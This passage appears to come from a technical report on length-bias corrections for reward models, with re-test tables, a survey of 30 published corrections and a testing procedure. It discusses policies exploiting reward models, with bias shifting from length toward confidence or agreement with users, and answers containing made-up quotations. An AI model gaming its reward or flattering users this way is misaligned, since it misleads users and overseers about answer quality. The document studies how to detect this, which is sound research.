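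A length penalty might also encourage agreement with the user. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit users who had described a personal conflict and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Answers that took the person's side were on average 124.5 characters shorter than those that did not. In the training runs, however, the penalty had no clear effect on how often the policy gave in to a user's objection. The policy already gave in very often before training, and giving in to an objection differs from taking someone's side in a conflict. The correlation shows only that a length penalty could replace a bias towards length with one towards agreement.

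### Re-testing two published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two corrections for length on the five reward models from Fein and colleagues' study. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts an estimated effect of length from the score, while Fein and colleagues' projection removes a direction for verbosity from the reward model's internal state. Each reward model chose the best of many answers to AlpacaEval prompts, before and after correction.

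Calibration reduced the correlation between score and length when answers to different prompts were pooled, but not among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-N compares. The average absolute correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037 in the pooled answers and rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, within prompts.

The table's length-adjusted win rate compares the answers chosen by the corrected reward model with those chosen by the original. A rate below 50% means the correction made the choices worse.

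| Reward model | Correlation with length, uncorrected | After projection | After calibration | Win rate, projection | Win rate, calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.005 | +0.048 | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.011 | −0.099 | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | +0.087 | −0.065 | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | +0.032 | −0.138 | 51.7% | 48.2% |
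| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | +0.041 | −0.228 | 51.8% | 51.2% |

After calibration, all three Skywork models penalised length within prompts, and two of them penalised it more strongly than they had rewarded it before. AllenAI-Llama-8B already penalised length, and calibration increased the penalty. On the mathematics problems in GSM8K, calibration instead raised the four newer models' correlations with length from close to zero to between +0.07 and +0.15. Only DeBERTa's correlation fell, from +0.297 to +0.015. AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy at choosing solutions to these problems fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

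Projection moved every correlation within prompts towards zero and improved the choices of four models. It almost eliminated AllenAI-Llama-8B's correlation with length, but led to the lowest win rate in the table for that model. Measuring within prompts is therefore better than pooling, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will choose better answers.

The comparison between the two methods needs some caution, because Lamparth and Fein helped develop projection and took part in this re-test. They built the projection from prompts like those in the test. For calibration, they used one default strength for all five models, as its inventors had. Tuning the strength for each model might give better results. The re-test also does not show that any bias moved, because it measured only length and quality. Overcorrection or harmful substitution could explain the cases where the choices got worse.

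### What published corrections have measured

Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. In five of them, true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test above. Another 12 found that the policy improved but did not report changes across a stated list of other surface features, so their results could be clean or contaminated successes. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence.

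Many of the 30 corrections in the survey may have worked as intended, but their published results can't rule out that the bias moved. The same is true of any correction checked only on fixed answers. For example, the gains on RM-Bench from SteerRM and from reweighting the training pairs don't show what a policy would learn from the corrected models.

### From a penalty to better labels

None of these experiments changed the labels. A penalty or a projection targets one feature of the score, whereas new verdicts change the reward model's training data and can alter all of its weights.

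The outcome classes still apply because they compare two policies regardless of why the reward models differ, so a developer can use them to compare a policy trained on quick verdicts with one trained on expert verdicts. The construction with four starting policies also still applies. It needs two reward models that weight length differently, whether because of a projection or new labels. Lamparth and colleagues are more cautious about DPO, where new labels change the policy directly. They expect audits to have the same weakness there but do not prove it.

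Whether better labels cause substitution is only an inference from the experiment with the penalty. In the earlier illustration, the result depends on which weights the new labels change:

| Labels | Weight on length | Weight on confidence | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick verdicts | 0.4 | 0.3 | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Experts who care less about length | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
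| Experts who also check confident claims | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.15 | 0.00 |

If the experts' verdicts lower only the weight on length, confidence rises twice as much as before. If they also lower the weight on confidence, neither feature moves as far as it did with quick verdicts. Hosking and colleagues' careful annotators found the most errors in assertive answers, so the last row is plausible for experts who check facts. But if the reward model can't detect those errors, it may keep its weight on confidence.

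### Running the test

The following procedure adapts Lamparth and colleagues' recommendations to a change of labels. It works equally well for a penalty or a projection.

1. Choose two starting policies from different model families, since the same reward model can lead to different outcomes with different starting policies.
2. Score one fixed set of answers with the old and the new reward model, and compare the standard deviations. If they differ, rescale the new scores to match.
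3. Optimise each starting policy against each reward model, using the same prompts and settings.
4. Measure length, confidence and agreement with the user in the resulting answers. Add any other feature that the reward model favoured in earlier tests, such as formatting.
5. Measure quality in a way that doesn't depend on the reward model or its labels.
6. For each starting policy, compare the results for the two reward models and find the outcome in the table above. Count a change only if it is larger than the sampling error.

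Best-of-N takes the least compute of the ways to do the third step, because it needs no training. With 500 prompts, two starting policies and 64 answers to each prompt from each policy, the developer samples 64,000 answers once and uses each reward model to choose among them. A developer who plans a long training run should also do some short ones, because reinforcement learning can find ways to exploit a reward model that sampling would miss.

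The short runs need several random seeds. At $\lambda = 8$, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy ran from 0.29 to 0.52. Sampling error from 1,000 questions would account for only about 0.03 on either side of the average, so most of the uncertainty came from differences between the four runs. Adding runs would therefore have narrowed the interval much more than adding questions.

To test confidence, the developer can ask the policy to state a probability with each answer and compare those probabilities with how often the answers are correct. To test agreement, the developer can have the policy answer each question twice, once after the user suggests a correct answer and once after the user suggests a wrong one. If the policy follows both kinds of suggestion more often than before, it has become more agreeable, but if it follows only the correct ones more often, it has become better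 at judging suggestions.

Measuring quality independently is the hardest part. Free-form questions with known answers are easy to score, and they revealed damage that MMLU missed. For tasks without an answer key, experts can compare answers chosen with the old and new reward models without knowing which model was used for each. They should not use the rubric that produced the training labels, because the judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study reversed their preference when they worked without the rubrics. A hundred comparisons can detect only a large change.

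If quality falls after a penalty or projection, the developer can repeat the test with the correction at a quarter, half and three quarters of its original strength. If a weaker version improves on the uncorrected model, the original correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is probably removing useful information along with the bias, and changing its strength won't fix that. New labels have no strength setting, but a developer can mix old and new verdicts in different proportions.

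A good result means only that the measured features did not change. Someone still has to read a sample of the answers and check their claims, because made-up quotations and invented details may not affect length, stated confidence or agreement.
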